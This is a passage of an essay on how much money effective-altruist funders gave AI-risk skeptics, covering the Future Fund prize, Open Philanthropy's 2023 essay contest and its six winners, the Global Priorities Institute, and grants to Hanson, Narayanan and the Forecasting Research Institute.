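Three weeks after that deadline, the Future Fund, the FTX foundation's grantmaker for long-term causes, offered far more prize money. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) published the fund's probabilities for three claims about AI and promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them past a set threshold. Very large changes to two of the estimates would earn $1.5 million. The fund wanted to know quickly if "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or if it should focus on AI even more.

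The thresholds ran in both directions, but skeptics needed weaker evidence to reach theirs. Moving from 15% (odds of 15 to 85) down to 7% (odds of 7 to 93) takes evidence strong enough to divide the odds by 2.3, while moving from 15% up to 35% takes evidence strong enough to multiply them by 3.1.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Prize | Skeptic's target | Change in odds | Worried side's target | Change in odds |
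|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | $500,000 | 7% | 2.3 | 35% | 3.1 |
| Same | 15% | $1.5 million | 3% | 5.7 | 75% | 17 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | $500,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 45% | 3.3 |
| Same | 20% | $1.5 million | 3% | 8.1 | 75% | 12 |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | $500,000 | 30% | 3.5 | none | |

By this measure skeptics had the easier target in every row. They still had to persuade people who had already committed a lot of money to the opposite view, and Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether such people would acknowledge a mistake. As a check, the fund planned a separate jury of superforecasters who could recommend prizes it had failed to award. If the jury thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes, the fund promised to pay at least $200,000, well below the $500,000 or $1.5 million it would have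 paid if it had been convinced itself.

The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one. The announcement listed essays by Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky and Ben Garfinkel as examples of older work that might have qualified.

FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes and suggesting that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy. The prize offer shows that a major funder wanted to hear from skeptics, but it is unknown whether an essay would have persuaded its staff to lower their estimate to 3%.

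### Six winning essays

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy opened a contest to replace the Future Fund's. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on two of the Future Fund's questions: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. They offered $225,000, more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum of $195,000. They accepted anything first posted after the day the Future Fund announced its prize, so that people who had written for that prize could still enter their work.

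The contest drew 135 entries. The winners, as listed by Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, were:

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|--|--|--|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun people's control |
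| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive about its goals by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events should set the starting estimate of an AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs "dissolves" much of the estimated risk |

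All six argued for lower risk or longer timelines, although Cohen's conclusion covers only one way of training AI. The judges valued Pope's essay far more than the EA Forum's voters did. Bates had also won $25,000 in the criticism contest for work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, winning $50,000 in a year for two critiques of things the movement relied on.

Nobody has published how many of the 135 entries argued in each direction, so it is hard to tell how surprising the result was. If the judges had ignored direction, all six winners would be skeptical about one time in 70 if half the entries were skeptical, and about one time in four if 80% were. But the judges did consider direction, because they wanted strong challenges to Open Philanthropy's existing views. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI, so the strongest challenges were likely to come from people who were less worried.

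The judges warned that they didn't endorse every winning argument, and that they sometimes liked an entry because it clearly stated a conclusion they rejected. One organiser told readers that the winners hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Unusually, the complaints about the judging came from people who weren't skeptics. One reader, who thought the danger was urgent, was still upset by the list because it made Open Philanthropy look as if it had stopped worrying at the worst possible time. Another had published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets and couldn't see why the judges had rated that essay so highly.

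Prizes do little, though, for a skeptic who wants to work on AI risk full-time. The prize money averaged about $1,670 per entry in 2023 and $350 per entry in the criticism contest, which is very little for the kind of critique that takes Thorstad a year. Contests therefore mostly attract people who already have a salary or who had written the essay for other reasons.

### A salary at Oxford

Thorstad himself held a salaried three-year research post at the Global Priorities Institute, a University of Oxford institute that studied how to do the most good and had close ties to effective altruism. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he recalled taking the post after looking for work in 2020, when universities were withdrawing job offers because of the pandemic. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He did so, and came to think that effective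 altruism was turning from well-supported work on poverty and health to something with much less evidence behind it.

The Global Priorities Institute's list of staff publications includes Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", his paper on what mathematical theorems about power-seeking AI fail to show, and two more on the value of reducing existential risk. He edited a book on longtermism with two colleagues there, including Hilary Greaves, who had co-written the best-known defence of longtermism. Thorstad is now an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University.

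In his 2023 reply to Banerjee, MacAskill, who also worked at the institute, wrote that most of its researchers were "pretty sceptical" of existential risk from AI. He had some reason to stress their doubts, because he was trying to reassure Banerjee that the movement's leading thinkers disagreed more than its social events suggested. Other researchers there took the danger seriously enough to write about how to build AI systems that people can shut down.

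A research post is better evidence than a prize because it pays someone for years before anyone knows what they will conclude. Thorstad's case shows that an institute close to the movement supported and published a critic. It is weaker evidence that the institute would have hired a known critic, because his opposition seems to have grown while he worked there. Philosophers also expect colleagues to attack each other's arguments, which employees of a campaign or a grantmaker may not.

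The institute closed at the end of July 2025, so it no longer provides these jobs. No public evidence seems to link the closure to its researchers' opinions about AI, and the closure affected believers and skeptics alike.

Pierson and Gibert's podcast is a small example of the same tolerance. They started it with an effective altruist grant, kept editorial control, and gave Thorstad a long interview episode in which he called the focus on existential risk from AI a mistake.

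### Grants to known doubters

Robin Hanson had argued for years against the fear that one AI system will suddenly improve itself and take over. Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed him about this in April 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University*, 2016). Two months later they recommended a three-year grant for him to study a different future, in which AI grows by gradually accumulating software and no single group controls it. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson gave the sum as $264,525 and said he had never before had support for his work on the future, even while he was writing a book. An addition in 2017 brought the total to $277,435 (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*).

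This grant is probably the clearest case of the funder paying a known skeptic to develop a skeptical view. Its staff had heard his objections in detail before they recommended the money. The grant is ten years old, and far fewer people in the movement worked on AI when it was made.

Open Philanthropy later recommended $863,143 to Princeton University for a project led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan is well known for his skepticism about superintelligence, and he and Sayash Kapoor write *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter based on the idea that AI will transform society in the way earlier technologies did. But the grant paid for a test of how well AI can do AI research, which people worried about AI risk also want to know. It shows that his opinions didn't disqualify him, but not that the funder would have paid him to write the newsletter.

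The largest sums went to the Forecasting Research Institute, which has no official position on AI but has repeatedly published low estimates of the danger. The institute won a $75,000 prize in 2023 for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters estimated a much lower risk than specialists did. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute received $150,000 to bring together people who disagreed about AI risk. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, dates the grant to March 2023 in *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project*. That April and May, the institute recruited 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, all specialists, to examine why they disagreed. The institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential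 catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The study was published in an academic journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

Neither result seems to have hurt the institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, it received $6.3 million over three years in December 2022 and another $10,080,000 in February 2025, long after the tournament's results came out. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts, which looks like the origin of the LEAP survey that Bouchard criticised. A funder that wanted to punish people for unwelcome results would not have kept funding them. However, the institute measures other people's opinions rather than arguing for its own, and its later surveys have also produced figures that people worried about AI risk like to quote.

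### How much of the money this is

The total depends heavily on what counts as money for skeptics.

| What the money was for | Awards | Total |
|--|--|--|
| Skeptical arguments, or studies of the disagreement | Hanson's grant, the six essays, the tournament prize and the 2023 collaboration | $727,435 |
| Other work by a known skeptic | Narayanan's benchmark | $863,143 |
| Forecasting in general | The Forecasting Research Institute's other grants | about $17.5 million |

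For comparison, FAR.AI received a single grant of $28,675,000 for AI safety research and field-building in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). That is 39 times the amount in the first row, which covers awards from 2016 to 2023, and nearly three times what the Forecasting Research Institute received earlier in 2025.

The awards' share of all AI safety funding is harder to calculate, because they cover ten years and one funder. In 2024, titotal put AI safety funding at roughly half a billion dollars. The first row is about 0.15% of that figure, the first two rows together are 0.3%, and all three are nearly 4%. The true shares are probably lower, since funding has continued since 2024. Pierson and Gibert noted that Open Philanthropy's yearly grants for global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics, had already risen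 by 700% between 2019 and 2022.

Even 0.15% doesn't show that the funder was unfair. A funder that believes AI could kill everyone will mostly pay people to prevent that, just as a malaria charity mostly pays for nets and medicine. Skeptics also have less to ask for, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no laboratory to build or policy to promote, and may need money only to explain that view.

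A sensible funder should still spend something on finding out whether it is wrong. Suppose it plans to spend $500 million on AI safety and sees a 10% chance that the money would do twice as much good elsewhere. If a research programme had a 20% chance of exposing such a mistake in time, it would be worth 10% of 20% of $500 million, or $10 million, which is 2% of the budget. These figures are invented, and a funder more confident in its view would arrive at less. But they suggest that funders have reason to pay skeptics even apart from fairness, and that a few contests may be too little even for a funder that is fairly sure it is right.

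### The applications nobody sees

Grant databases list only successful applicants, so they don't show whether a funder accepts skeptics at a lower rate than other applicants. For example, a funder might accept 200 of 1,000 ordinary applications for AI safety work and also make four grants to skeptics. Its public record would be the same however many skeptics had applied. If 20 applied, it accepted one in five, the same rate as for everybody else. If 40 applied, it accepted skeptics at half the normal rate. If only ten applied, because rumours that applying was pointless kept most skeptics away, it accepted them at twice the normal rate.

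A funder could publish how many skeptical applications it received and how many it accepted, without naming anyone. That would help somewhat. But if it accepted four out of 20, its long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so it would take many years of applications to detect moderate bias. Readers would also need an independent assessment of how good the applications were. Outside reviewers, ideally including some who doubt AI risk, could score a sample of old applications and compare their scores with the funder's decisions.

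The contests are easier to check, because many of the people who lost posted their essays publicly. Anyone could read the losing entries from 2022 that were skeptical about AI, perhaps starting with Fodor's, and judge whether any were better than the winners.
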